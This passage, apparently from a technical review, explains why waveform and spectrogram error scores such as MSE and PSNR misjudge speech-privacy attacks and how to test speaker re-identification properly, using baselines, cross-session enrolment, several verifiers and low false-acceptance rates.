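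MSE and MAE do not depend on where in a recording the errors occur, so errors confined to the vowels count the same as equally large errors confined to the pauses. Wang and Bovik point out that using MSE to judge fidelity means assuming that all samples are equally important and that the order of the samples, the signs of the errors and the relation between error and signal do not matter. They show that these assumptions fail for images, and expect similar problems with speech. MAE rests on the same assumptions.

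### Averages over many recordings

A tester with many recordings can compute a PSNR for each and average the results, or average the MSEs and convert that average to a PSNR. If two recordings have MSEs of 0.1 and 0.001, their PSNRs are 10 and 30 dB, which average 20 dB. Their mean MSE is 0.0505, which converts to 13.0 dB.

*On the Computation of PSNR for a Set of Images or Video* (Keleş, Yılmaz and colleagues, 2021) shows that averaging PSNRs is equivalent to using the geometric mean of the MSEs, so the result is never lower than the PSNR of their arithmetic mean. The calculated gap is about 2.5 dB when the errors follow an exponential distribution, with many small errors and a few large ones. On 100 photographs enlarged by a neural network, the gap was 2.1 dB. This gap can make a correct table look wrong. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compares ten reconstruction attacks on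 image models, lists a mean MSE of 0.128 for the DeepDream attack, which converts to 8.9 dB, and a mean PSNR of 9.2 dB.

Either average can hide a serious leak. If an attack recovers five recordings out of 100 almost perfectly, with an MSE of 0.00001, and gets an MSE of 0.01 on the rest, the mean PSNR is 21.5 dB and the PSNR of the mean MSE is 20.2 dB. Both are close to the 20 dB of a typical failure, although the protection has failed for five recordings. A privacy test should therefore report the distribution of scores, or at least the attack's best few.

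The score also depends on which original the tester compares with each reconstruction. Wen and colleagues matched each reconstructed face to the nearest training image in the same class. As the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images, DeepDream's PSNR rose from 9.2 to 14.0 dB, while the share of training images matched to at least one reconstruction fell from 100% to 7.6%. Part of the rise probably comes from the matching itself, because the nearest of many candidates tends to be closer than the nearest of a few. Matching can raise the score in the same way when a speech attack returns a batch of recordings in unknown order.

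### Peak, scale and domain

Audio samples stored as decimals run from −1 to 1, which suggests a peak of 1 for PSNR. Some software instead uses the full range from lowest to highest value, which is 2 and raises the PSNR by 6.0 dB. A tester may also use the loudest sample in each file as the peak. If that sample is 0.3, the PSNR is 10.5 dB lower than with a peak of 1.

MSE also depends on scale, since doubling every value quadruples it. In *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to remove small disturbances added to speech to mislead speaker recognition, and they report waveform MSEs as high as 1,451. Samples on the usual scale of −1 to 1 cannot give an MSE above 4, so these figures must come from a larger scale and are not directly comparable with results on the usual one.

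Some procedures adjust the reconstruction before scoring it. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, published a PSNR algorithm for video that first fits the processed pixel values to the originals with a straight line, which removes differences in contrast and brightness. The audio equivalent would remove a difference in volume. Without that step, an otherwise perfect copy at half the amplitude has an MSE equal to a quarter of the original's power.

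Log-mel spectrograms have no obvious peak value to use in PSNR. Software usually sets a floor and raises every quieter value to it, and the range from this floor to the maximum can serve as the peak. If that range is 80 dB and the root-mean-square error is 8 dB, the PSNR is 20 dB. Lowering the floor by 20 dB raises the PSNR to 21.9 dB, even if neither spectrogram changes.

The domain in which the error is computed matters more. A Fourier transform scaled to preserve energy leaves the MSE unchanged, but taking magnitudes, averaging into mel bands and taking logarithms can all change it. Suppose a reconstruction doubles the energy of a loud spectrogram cell from 1 to 2 and that of a quiet cell from 0.001 to 0.002. The squared errors are 1 and 0.000001 on a linear scale, but both errors are 3 dB on a logarithmic scale. The loudest vowels therefore dominate a linear score, while faint background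 noise counts as much as speech in a logarithmic one.

*Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* (2023) reconstructed 400 speech samples from gradients and reported a mean MSE of 0.0002 for the mel spectrograms and 0.0095 for the waveforms. If the peak value were 1, these errors would correspond to PSNRs of 37.0 and 20.2 dB.

### Why the waveform score depends on phase

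The MSE between two waveforms depends on their powers and on how closely they move together:

MSE = mean(x²) + mean(y²) − 2 · mean(xy)

If both have power P, meaning the average of the squared samples, and their correlation is ρ, this becomes

MSE = 2P(1 − ρ)

If a recording has power P = 0.005 and a peak of 1, a silent reconstruction (y = 0 throughout) has an MSE of P, or 0.005.

| Reconstruction | MSE | PSNR |
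|---|---|---|
| Silence | P = 0.005 | 23.0 dB |
| Copy of equal power, uncorrelated with the original | 2P = 0.010 | 20.0 dB |
| Original with its polarity inverted | 4P = 0.020 | 17.0 dB |

The inverted copy flips the sign of every sample in the original. It sounds the same and has the same STFT magnitudes, so a speaker verifier that works from log-mel spectrograms would compute the same embedding for both. Yet the inverted copy scores the lowest of the three. A reconstruction as loud as the original scores better than silence only if its correlation with the original exceeds 0.5.

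A short delay can worsen the score in a similar way. A 200 Hz tone repeats every 5 milliseconds, so a delay of 2.5 milliseconds, or 40 samples at 16 kHz, inverts it. At 1,000 Hz, 8 samples are enough. In Wang and Bovik's example with images, shifting a photograph slightly to one side raised its MSE to about 870, although viewers barely notice the change. Noise, blur and heavy compression each visibly damaged the picture but gave an MSE of only about 310.

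The problem affects most attacks that rebuild a spectrogram first, because they have to estimate the phase afterwards. In *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, a 2019 study of sound classifiers, audio rebuilt with the original phase had a signal-to-noise ratio above 90 dB, but the ratio stayed below 20 dB with Griffin-Lim phases.

Most evidence of a speaker's identity can survive the loss of phase. In *Where Does Timbre Hide?*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) kept the STFT magnitudes of speech recordings and randomised the phases, which should leave a waveform nearly uncorrelated with the original. The gap between same-speaker and different-speaker similarity was still 82% of its original size with one verification network and 77% with another. When they kept the phases and randomised the magnitudes, the gap disappeared.

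Silence also scores better on quieter recordings. When the recording's power is 0.0005, silence has a PSNR of 33.0 dB, so a reconstruction with a respectable-looking PSNR of 30 dB would be further from the original than silence is.

### Why spectrogram scores can miss the speaker

Comparing spectrograms removes the phase problem, but differences between speakers may still contribute little to the score. The reason lies in what minimises the MSE. For any guess g(z) that an attacker makes from a protected representation z, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

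E‖x − g(z)‖² = E‖x − E[x|z]‖² + E‖E[x|z] − g(z)‖²

Here E[x|z] is the conditional mean, the same weighted average that training with squared error moves a decoder towards. The cross term is zero because, for any given z, the deviations of x from that mean average to zero. The attacker can change only the term that contains g(z), which is zero when the guess g(z) equals the conditional mean.

Now suppose that every log-mel value is the sum of an overall average, a contribution from the speaker and an independent contribution from everything else, including the words. Set the total variance to 1 and let the speaker account for 0.05 of it, a figure chosen only for illustration. An attacker who knows nothing guesses the overall average and has an MSE of 1. An attacker who knows exactly who is speaking, but nothing else, guesses that person's average and has an MSE of 0.95. The improvement in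 PSNR is

10 · log₁₀(1 / 0.95) = 0.22 dB

Complete knowledge of the speaker improves the score by only 0.22 dB here, a difference few readers would notice in a table. An attacker who recovers everything except the speaker has an MSE of 0.05, which is 13.0 dB better than the overall average. If that attacker puts the correct words and timing into another person's voice, the missing voice and the wrong one each add 0.05, so the MSE is 0.10, still a 10.0 dB improvement.

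The speaker's actual share of the variance depends on the recordings and the features. Kajarekar and Hermansky, in *Analysis of Information in Speech based on MANOVA*, measured it in telephone speech from 207 people, using log energies in 15 frequency bands. Differences between phones, the individual sounds of speech, accounted for 35.3% of the variance, and differences between speakers and their telephone channels accounted for 41.1%. They could not separate speaker from channel with this data, and they attribute the speaker-and-channel information below about 200 Hz to the telephones. Even if all 41.1% came from the speaker, knowing the speaker alone would improve PSNR by at most about 2.3 dB. The share can be much smaller in learned features. *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces* (2023) found far less variance between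 speakers than between phones.

A small share of the variance can identify someone because a speaker's contribution persists while the words change. In the example above, averaging 100 independent frames cuts the variance of everything else from 0.95 to 0.0095 but leaves the speaker's variance at 0.05, about five times as much. Real frames are not independent, and the effects of the room and microphone also persist, so a real system needs more speech and a better method than averaging. Even so, *Effect of utterance duration and phonetic content on speaker identification* (2024) found that the plain average of the log-mel frames is a significant source of information about the speaker in good-quality recordings. MSE does not combine evidence across frames in this way, because it squares the error in each cell before averaging.

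Speech synthesisers produce the same blurring as decoders trained on squared error. *Arabic TTS with FastPitch* (2025) notes that researchers commonly blame it on losses that compare spectrograms cell by cell. MAE does not solve the problem, because its best guess is the median of the possible values. If a harmonic has an energy of 1 in 30% of the spectrograms that fit the input and 0 in the rest, the best guess is 0.3 under MSE and 0 under MAE, which deletes the harmonic. *GrainSpeech* (2026) reports that a synthesiser trained on absolute error produced smoother spectrograms than those of real speech, and that an objective designed to restore fine variation raised an automatic rating of speech quality from 3.80 to 4.09. *Revisiting Over-Smoothness in Text to Speech* (2022) also reports sharper spectrograms from losses that allow for several possible outputs.

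A generative model that draws one realistic spectrogram at random from all those that fit z gives sharper output than the conditional mean, but on average it has exactly twice the MSE, so its PSNR is 3 dB lower. A tester who chooses the attack with the best PSNR will therefore tend to choose a blurred one and may underestimate what an attacker could learn about the voice. Chi, Owusu and colleagues (2018) used MSE to assess a defence for images in *Privacy Partitioning*, and warn that blurring can greatly change an image's appearance with little change in squared error. They also measured how often a classifier still recognised the recovered images.

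### The baselines every table needs

A PSNR of 20 dB is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what an attacker could score without breaking the protection. The table below shows five baselines for the two examples above. The log-mel column gives each baseline's PSNR relative to that of the average spectrogram, again assuming that the speaker accounts for 5% of the variance.

| Baseline | Waveform PSNR (power 0.005, peak 1) | Log-mel PSNR, relative to the average spectrogram |
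|---|---|---|
| Silence | 23.0 dB | depends on the floor, usually far below 0 dB |
| Average spectrogram | needs an estimated phase | 0 dB |
| Another recording of the same speaker | about 20.0 dB | −2.8 dB |
| A recording of another speaker | about 20.0 dB | −3.0 dB |
| Unprotected analysis and resynthesis | must be measured | must be measured |

Silence is a strong baseline for waveforms but a weak one for log-mel spectrograms, so testers use the average spectrogram there instead. An attack that scores no better than this average may have learned nothing from the protected representation. The tester should compute the average from people outside the test set, because an average of the target's own speech already contains information about the voice that the attacker is supposed to recover.

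Comparing the two baselines made from other recordings shows whether the score responds to the speaker. Both recordings should match the target in length and loudness but contain different words. They tie in the waveform column because two unrelated recordings are almost uncorrelated, whoever is speaking. In the log-mel column they differ by 0.22 dB. If the gap is as small in real data, the score cannot show whether the attack recovered the speaker's identity. A third recording, in which another person says the target's words with the same timing, is also useful because it would score about 10 dB above the average spectrogram in the example despite having the wrong voice.

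For the last baseline, the tester converts the original recording to the type of spectrogram that the attack rebuilds and then back to audio, with no protection or attack in between. This measures the error from the conversion alone. In the 2023 study of speech gradients, the mean waveform MSE was 0.0097 for audio made from the true mel spectrograms and 0.0095 for audio made from those recovered by the attack. The attack therefore added no measurable waveform error to that of the conversion. If the recordings had an average power of about 0.005, a silent output would have had an MSE of about 0.005, roughly half of either result.

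### Other audio scores

The scale-invariant signal-to-noise ratio, or SI-SNR, first finds the multiple of the original that best fits the reconstruction, and then compares its power with that of the remaining error:

SI-SNR = 10 · log₁₀(‖αx‖² / ‖y − αx‖²), where α = (x · y) / ‖x‖²

Changing the volume no longer affects the score, and neither does inverting the polarity, since α can be negative. Delays and phase errors still lower it. In their work on adversarial disturbances, Chen and colleagues counted speech as restored when its SI-SNR exceeded 50 dB and its MSE was close to 0. They gave neither score for a generative model's output, because its samples did not line up with the original's.

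Short-time objective intelligibility (STOI) estimates how understandable speech is by correlating the rise and fall of energy in the original and the reconstruction, in each frequency band, over stretches of about 0.4 seconds. Because it uses energy rather than the waveform, phase errors have little effect on the score, but the two recordings must be aligned in time. In the gradient study, the attack's audio scored 0.80 on STOI, against 0.81 for the resynthesised originals, which suggests that much of the speech was intelligible despite the poor waveform MSE.

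PESQ, the perceptual evaluation of speech quality, predicts the average rating that listeners would give. Aalto University's *Objective estimators for perceptual quality* states that PESQ was designed for narrow-band telephone speech. PESQ does not test who is speaking, so somebody else's pleasant voice can lose points only for its acoustic differences from the original.

Multi-resolution spectral distance compares STFT magnitudes computed with several frame lengths and averages the differences. Long frames separate the harmonics of a voice, and short frames locate sudden sounds such as the burst of a "t". The measure ignores phase but still averages over cells, so the variance argument applies to it. Mel-cepstral distortion compares the smooth outlines of two spectra, which reflect the shape of the vocal tract. *MindVoice* (2026), which reconstructs speech from brain signals, reports this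 distortion and the MSE between mel spectrograms, but uses a speaker-verification network to test whether the voice is preserved.

*From Sound to Occupancy* (2026), a study of audio sensors that detect whether rooms are in use, also measures the recovery of speech and of speaker identity separately. It scores rebuilt speech by STOI and by the share of words that a recogniser recovers in the right order. For identity, it trains a classifier on the protected representation itself and compares the classifier's accuracy with the 2.5% expected from guessing among 40 speakers.

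## Testing whether the speaker can be identified

In a speaker test, the tester passes each rebuilt recording to speaker-recognition software and counts how often the software matches it to the right person. Rebuilding audio is only one way to get at the voice, so a complete test also includes an attacker who works on the protected representation directly. The steps are:

1. Choose speakers whose recordings played no part in training the defence. Enrol each one with unprotected speech from a different session from the one under attack.
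2. Protect the test recordings, run the attack on them and keep every output, including the bad ones.
3. Compare each output with the enrolled speech, using several verifiers that the designers did not use to tune the defence.
4. Repeat the comparisons with other people's rebuilt recordings and with unprotected originals, to find the lowest and highest results the test can give.
5. Freeze the defence and train a new attacker to recognise speakers from the protected representation itself.

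### Enrolling from a different session

Speaker embeddings retain traces of the room, the microphone and the occasion. *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors*, a 2019 study of an early neural embedding, tested whether a classifier could identify which of 848 sessions a recording came from. The classifier was right 45% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Part of that success came from recognising the speaker, since most of the wrong answers were other sessions by the same person.

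If the tester enrols the target with the same recording that is under attack, the verifier may match details of that recording, such as background hum, the words spoken or a blocked nose. The result would then overstate what a real attacker could do, because someone who already had the original recording would not need to reconstruct it.

The inflation can be large. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (2017) describes an attack that rebuilt faces from stored templates. The table shows how often a face matcher accepted the faces rebuilt by one version of the attack, at a threshold where it wrongly accepted 0.1% of pairs of different people.

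| Compared with | Rebuilt faces accepted | Real photographs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The source photograph | 95.20% | 100% |
| Another photograph of the same person | 53.91% | 97.33% |

Real photographs lost less than 3 points when the comparison photograph changed, while the rebuilt faces lost 41, so the matcher was not the main problem. The rebuilt faces lost more because much of what they shared with the source photograph was specific to that photograph rather than to the person. The same-source figure can still be used to judge whether a thief could use a stolen template to get into the system it came from.

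*AegisVox* (2026), a study of privacy protection for long clinical conversations, reports enrolling speakers with original speech from the recording under test. Its comparisons between different people also come from within a single conversation, so same-speaker and different-speaker pairs share much of their acoustic setting. This should remove part of the advantage of enrolling from the same recording, but not the part that comes from a speaker's mood or distance from the microphone that day.

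Different utterances can still come from the same session. For VoxCeleb, a collection of celebrity interviews, *Rethinking Session Variability* (2023) treats all clips from one video as a single session, and this is a sensible rule for choosing enrolment speech too. *The Voiceprint Fallacy*, a review by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists other conditions worth varying, including speaking style, emotional state, age and the amount of speech. It also recounts how Lawrence Kersta promoted the "voiceprint" in 1962 with a reported identification accuracy of 99.65%. His experiments used contemporary recordings, isolated words and a closed list of speakers.

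### Using several verifiers

If designers train a defence to fool one verifier, that verifier's failure shows only that the training worked. Testing on one network can also overstate an attack's success, because an attack that searches for audio with the right embedding in that network can score well there without closely matching the target in any other.

*Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026), a study of speaker impersonation, reports success against five target systems at two thresholds each. It notes that recovering an embedding in the attacker's own model does not guarantee success on a target whose embedding space is arranged differently. For faces, *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning* (2020) describes four tests, one for each combination of the same or a different source image and the same or a different feature extractor. Success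 with a different image and a different extractor is the best evidence that an attack has recovered the person's identity.

An attacker would use whichever verifier works best, so the tester should report the best result as well as the spread across verifiers. The tester should choose the best verifier using a separate set of speakers, because the highest score on the test set is partly due to chance.

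### What a reconstruction can prove

Let S be the speaker, Z the protected representation and X̂ the reconstruction. The mutual information I(S; Z) is the amount, in bits, by which seeing Z reduces uncertainty about S. If the attacker computes X̂ from Z, with no other information about who is speaking in that recording, then

I(S; X̂) ≤ I(S; Z)

This is the data processing inequality. To derive it, expand the information that Z and X̂ jointly give about S in two ways:

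I(S; Z, X̂) = I(S; Z) + I(S; X̂ | Z) = I(S; X̂) + I(S; Z | X̂)

The term I(S; X̂ | Z) is zero because, given Z, the reconstruction adds only the attacker's own random noise. The term I(S; Z | X̂) cannot be negative, so removing both terms leaves the inequality.

Suppose 40 people, half of them women, are equally likely to be speaking, and the representation Z preserves only the speaker's sex. Identifying the speaker takes log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits, and Z provides 1 bit. A generative decoder may turn Z into a lifelike voice, but that voice cannot provide more than 1 bit about who spoke.

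If verifiers match reconstructions to the right people more often than chance, the representation Z must contain information about the speaker. A failed reconstruction does not show that Z lacks this information, because the decoder may have discarded it.

An attack proves leakage only if Z is its only source of information about the speaker. If the tester also gives a speech generator the target's true embedding, the output will resemble the target whatever Z contains. The batch objective that Zeng and Rudzicz print has a similar flaw because it compares the candidate with the true spectrogram.

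Reconstruction can nevertheless help an attacker, because mutual information takes no account of how hard the information is to use. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version that does. They fix a family V of predictors that the observer is able to run, and measure how much the best of them improves when given Z:

I_V(Z → S) = H_V(S) − H_V(S | Z)

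H_V(S) is the lowest average prediction loss that any member of V achieves without seeing Z, and H_V(S | Z) is the lowest average loss when Z is available. Their example is an encrypted message, which in principle determines the plain text but is useless to a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption makes the existing information usable without creating new information in the ordinary sense.

An attacker who has only a ready-made verifier is in a similar position. The verifier accepts only audio, not a table of intermediate features, so I_V(Z → S) is zero for this attacker. A decoder can turn the table into audio that the verifier can score. A colleague might also recognise the voice in that audio, and a thief could play it to a telephone banking system.

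### Training an attacker on the representation

Training an attack directly on the protected representation avoids losing speaker information through a poor decoder. The simplest attack trains a classifier to identify speakers from a fixed list, which requires labelled, protected recordings of the targets. A more widely applicable attack trains an embedding network on other people's protected speech, then compares a target's protected recording with enrolment speech that the attacker has protected in the same way. The tester should hold out whole sessions when evaluating the classifier and whole people when evaluating the embedding network.

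The speaker classifier in *From Sound to Occupancy* is a two-layer recurrent network with 128 units in each direction, trained for 40 epochs on speakers who were not in the encoder's training data. An attacker could train a much larger classifier.

Researchers must freeze the defence before testing it. In *21Codec*, Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens (2026) built an audio codec that turns speech into discrete tokens at 800 bits per second. The codec is meant to keep the speaker's identity out of the tokens and to add a voice at the decoder from a separate embedding. They trained a classifier to recognise speakers from the tokens while training the codec to make that classifier fail. They then froze the codec and trained a probe, a separate classifier used only for measurement.

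The probe identified the correct speaker from 41,481 candidates for 5.14% of 5,000 utterances. Its accuracy was 7.36% for a version of the codec without the speaker-hiding measures. If all speakers are equally likely, a random guess is right 0.00241% of the time. The two results are therefore about 2,130 and 3,050 times chance, so the 5.14% result does not indicate near-total protection.

The codec's tokens still identified some speakers even though little of the source speaker remained in the output audio. When the decoder supplied another person's voice, the cosine similarity between the output and the source speaker averaged 0.283, compared with 0.191 between recordings of different people. Listening to the output alone would therefore have suggested better protection than the tokens provided.

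The multiples of chance may overstate the attack's success, however, because 30% of the codec's training examples came from only 44 audiobook readers. If the test utterances followed the same proportions, an attacker who always named the same one of those readers would be right about 0.7% of the time, and an accuracy of 7.36% would be only 11 times as high. A tester should therefore report the accuracy of the best constant guess as well as uniform chance. All the test speakers appeared in the training data, and only 355 of the 5,000 utterances were held out. Accuracy on those 355 was higher, at 11.0% with the speaker-hiding measures and 15.8% without, so memorised utterances do not explain the result.

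### Acceptance rate, floor and ceiling

The most direct measure for verification is the share of reconstructions that a verifier accepts as the target speaker at a stated false-acceptance rate. This share is meaningful only alongside the false-acceptance rate, because a verifier that accepts everyone would also accept every reconstruction. Testers usually set the acceptance threshold using ordinary speech, for example at the score that 1% of different-speaker pairs exceed.

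The 1% false-acceptance rate may not hold for rebuilt audio. Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021), in *Out of a hundred trials*, point out that a threshold gives exactly the chosen rate only on the data used to set it. One verifier they tested separated speakers almost perfectly on very clean speech, with an EER of about 0.1%, but its scores had shifted so far that it made poor decisions. The metallic sound of Griffin-Lim audio could cause a similar shift.

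The tester should therefore measure a floor and a ceiling, much as fidelity scores need baselines. The floor is the acceptance rate when the verifier compares rebuilt recordings of other people with the target. The ceiling is the rate for the target's unprotected test recordings after the same conversion to a spectrogram and back. With an acceptance rate of 40%, a floor of 1% and a ceiling of 95%, the attack covers

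(40 − 1) / (95 − 1) = 0.41

or 41% of the possible range. This is not the share of speakers whom the attack can identify. The tester should also publish the three original figures, because an acceptance rate of 36.5% with a floor of 20% and a ceiling of 60% gives 41% too, from a much worse test.

### What the equal error rate hides

Studies of voice privacy most often report the EER, and treat a value near 50% as good protection. Brümmer and colleagues prove a property of the EER that makes it a poor guide to an attacker's best results. Let π be the share of comparisons in which both recordings really come from the same person. A perfectly calibrated verifier that minimises its errors has an error rate of at most

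min(π, 1 − π, EER)

The slope of the error rate with respect to π equals the miss rate minus the false-acceptance rate, so the error rate peaks where the two are equal. Its value at the peak is the EER. A bank can use the EER as a cautious estimate of its verifier's error rate. In a privacy test, the EER can overstate the protection, because it is the attacker's error rate at the value of π least favourable to the attacker.

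An attack can also have a high EER and still identify a minority of recordings with confidence. Suppose it recovers the voice perfectly for 20% of recordings, and for the other 80% produces scores no different from those of strangers. At the threshold where both error rates equal e, a fraction e of strangers score above the threshold, so a fraction 1 − e of the unrecovered recordings fall below it and are missed. This gives e = 0.8(1 − e), so e = 44.4%. That is close to the 50% expected by chance, although the attacker can identify one recording in five with almost no false alarms. *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026) likewise acknowledges that the EER can stay stable while the risk to particular people changes.

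In *VoxGuard*, Tsaprazlis, Lertpetchpun and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in anonymised speech. Their attacker retrained a speaker network on anonymised recordings, then compared each test utterance with many enrolment utterances. One scoring rule averaged the enrolment embeddings, and the other kept only the best match.

| Scoring rule and enrolment utterances | EER | Accepted at 0.1% false acceptance | Accepted at 0.01% false acceptance |
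|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 30 | 36.3% | 1.15% | 0.18% |
| Best of 30 | 35.1% | 19.31% | 18.83% |
| Average of 200 | 36.5% | 1.16% | 0.28% |
| Best of 200 | 20.8% | 58.72% | 52.82% |

With 30 utterances, the two rules differ by about one point in EER, but at 0.01% false acceptance the best-match rule accepts about 100 times as many true pairs as the other. The 0.01% result is imprecise because only five of the test's 50,000 different-speaker pairs may pass at that rate. At 0.1%, where 50 may pass, the difference is still 17-fold. Retraining was essential to the attack. Without it, the best-match rule with 30 utterances gave an EER of 48.5% and accepted 0.08% of true pairs at 0.01% false acceptance.

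The best-match rule needs only one close match, which can be with an utterance from the same session. Some of the rule's advantage may come from such matches, so it is particularly important to test this kind of attack with utterances from separate sessions.

The appropriate false-acceptance rate depends on the attacker's goal. A rate of 1% may be low enough to check a hunch about one colleague. An attacker who searches 100,000 customers at 0.1% will get about 100 wrong names along with the correct one, if it is found.

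### Identification and rank

The identification rate is the share of test recordings for which the right person ranks first in a list of N people, and its chance level is 1/N. The top-k hit rate is the share for which the right person is among the first k. It suits an attacker who can check a shortlist by other means, but its chance level rises with k, and a large k can exaggerate a modest leak or hide a serious one.

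Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Identity Leakage in Speaker De-identification Systems*, tested five real-time voice disguises at NIST, the US standards institute. They used telephone speech from 223 people with at least five sessions each. Three speaker-recognition systems had equal error rates (EERs) of 3.6% to 4.4% on the unprotected speech. In the table, the EER ranges cover all three systems and two disguised voices per speaker, while the hit rates are averages over two of the systems.

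| Disguise | EER | Right speaker first | Right speaker in top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 50% expected | 0.48% | 21.48% |
| VOXLET | 33.6–36.6% | 12.29% | 45.05% |
| RASP | 30.0–41.8% | 3.02% | 24.89% |
| kNN-VC (baseline) | 32.2–38.8% | 3.01% | 24.80% |
| SHADOW | 42.6–46.0% | 0.86% | 11.39% |
| PHORTRESS | 46.6–51.1% | 0.72% | 10.53% |

With VOXLET, the weakest disguise, the right speaker ranked in the top 50 for 45% of recordings, only about twice chance, but ranked first for 12.29%, about 26 times chance. RASP and kNN-VC have EERs similar to VOXLET's, but the right speaker ranked first about a quarter as often with them.

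SHADOW and PHORTRESS score above the random ranking for first place but below it at the top 50, probably because the candidates are segments of speech, several per person, rather than people. The mean rank under random ordering is 736, which would be impossible in a list of 223 people. Fifty random segments come from about 45 different people, but the 50 nearest segments may come from far fewer if a disguised voice resembles a handful of speakers. A score below chance at the top 50 therefore doesn't indicate extra protection. The recognisers were ready-made, and retraining them on disguised speech might have raised all the hit rates.

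Similarity rank disclosure uses every rank instead of a single cut-off. Bäckström, Vali and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing*, introduced the method. The tester ranks all N enrolled speakers by similarity to each test recording, notes where the true speaker comes, and computes the share pₖ of recordings at each rank k. The disclosure at that rank, in bits, is

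dₖ = log₂(N · pₖ)

The original formula has a different sign, but only this version gives zero for random ranking. The mean disclosure is the average of dₖ over the test recordings, and the maximum disclosure is the largest dₖ. The maximum describes the rank with the most disclosure, not the least-protected person, because each pₖ pools all the speakers.

In *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026) applied the measure to anonymised speech from 40 people, so a random guess at the speaker would be right 2.5% of the time. Two of the anonymisation systems, T8-5 and T10-2, had almost the same equal error rate (EER).

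| System | EER | Right speaker first | Mean disclosure | Maximum disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T8-5 | 40.9% | 4.62% | 0.03 bits | 0.88 bits |
| T10-2 | 40.8% | 69.37% | 3.12 bits | 4.79 bits |

Chandra and colleagues suspect that T10-2 left the enrolment recordings in the speakers' own voices. The standard EER test would then have compared unprotected enrolment speech with protected test speech, and the mismatch would have produced a high error rate. Their test pooled both sets, so it could compare unprotected recordings with each other. The 69% therefore reflects a fault in how the system was applied, and probably reveals little about the strength of its voice conversion.

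Sampling noise alone can produce very small disclosures. The published percentages are all consistent with 800 test inputs, and 800 random results spread over 40 ranks would give a mean disclosure of about 0.035 bits. T8-5's disclosure of 0.03 bits is no higher than that, although its first-place rate of 4.62% still suggests a slight leak.

### Uneven risk and small samples

These averages can conceal large differences between people. In *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) tested 4,949 speakers individually. An attack succeeded if the speaker's protected speech was more similar to that person's enrolment speech than to anyone else's in the pool. Each speaker faced 55 tests, with pools of 21 to 22,024 people. They repeated the tests under 18 conditions, which combined two anonymisers, three attack networks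 and three amounts of speech.

Most speakers were linked either almost never or almost always. With one utterance, most scored close to zero, while with five utterances, most were linked in all 55 tests. Testing single utterances can therefore badly underestimate the risk from a whole conversation. The speakers who were easiest to link also changed with the conditions. Only five were in this group in all 18 conditions, but 4,300 were in it at least once. A tester therefore cannot assume that a voice found safe against one attacker is safe against another.

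Such polarised results make a count of zero harder to interpret. Suppose an attack fails in all 400 trials. If the trials are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)⁴⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.75%, which is therefore the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate. In a database of a million customers, that is 7,500 people.

If the 400 trials consist of 20 recordings from each of 20 people, they are not independent. In the extreme case where the attack always works on some people and never on others, the test has only 20 independent results, and the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 14% on the share of people who are identifiable. Recruiting more speakers lowers that bound more than recording the same ones again.

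If the verifier accepts no reconstructions, the test may be broken. At a false-acceptance rate of 1%, about four of 400 recordings by strangers should pass by accident, and the chance that none do is 1.8%. The verifier may be rejecting the audio for its artefacts, in which case the ceiling will probably be low too.

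## Where fidelity scores and speaker recovery disagree

Few speech studies score the same attack on both similarity to the original recording and success at identifying the speaker. In those that do, the two scores can differ greatly in size and even rank two representations in opposite orders. Research on faces offers more evidence, but only some of it applies to voices.

### One-second commands rebuilt from gradients

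*Speech Privacy Leakage from Shared Gradients in Distributed Learning* compared two kinds of feature under the same attack. In the simulated system, a device trains a small keyword-spotting network on one-second recordings of ten commands, such as "yes", "left" and "stop". The device computes a gradient from a single recording and sends that gradient to the server. The attacker makes two attempts of 8,000 steps each to find features whose gradient matches the one sent, keeps the better match, and turns it into audio with Griffin-Lim.

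The network took 32-band mel spectrograms as input in one version of the experiment and 32 MFCCs per frame in the other. The researchers rebuilt 400 recordings from each and used the speaker network ECAPA-TDNN to compare every rebuilt recording with its original.

| Average over 400 recordings | Mel spectrograms | MFCCs |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform MSE | 0.0095 | 0.0153 |
| PSNR calculated from that MSE, at peak 1 | 20.2 dB | 18.2 dB |
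| STOI (intelligibility) | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| PESQ (speech quality) | 2.04 | 1.39 |
| Speaker similarity | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Accepted as the same speaker | 90.5% | 2.5% |

The waveform scores suggest two mediocre attacks about 2 dB apart, but the verifier accepted one set of recordings 36 times as often as the other. MSE does put the two attacks in the right order. However, the difference between their averages, 0.0058, is less than half the standard deviation across the mel recordings, 0.0129, so the MSE of a single clip says little about which group it belongs to. (The paper's text gives the mel recordings an MSE below 0.001. That contradicts its own table, and the table is more credible because even audio made from the true mel spectrograms had a larger error than that.)

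Most of the damage to the audio came from the gradient search, so the 2.5% does not show that MFCCs hide the speaker. Audio that the researchers made directly from the true MFCCs had a STOI of 0.79, almost as high as that of audio made from the true mel spectrograms. They suggest that the search worked poorly because the coefficients vary widely and small errors in them matter a lot. They report only one set of search settings for both kinds of feature, and an attacker who tuned the search for MFCCs might do better.

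The 90.5% also calls for caution. The verifier compared each rebuilt clip with its source recording, so both contained the same word, room and microphone. Same-source comparisons inflated the results of the 2017 attack on face templates and may do so here. The published averages and spreads suggest an acceptance threshold of about 0.25, but the study gives no false-acceptance rate for clips this short.

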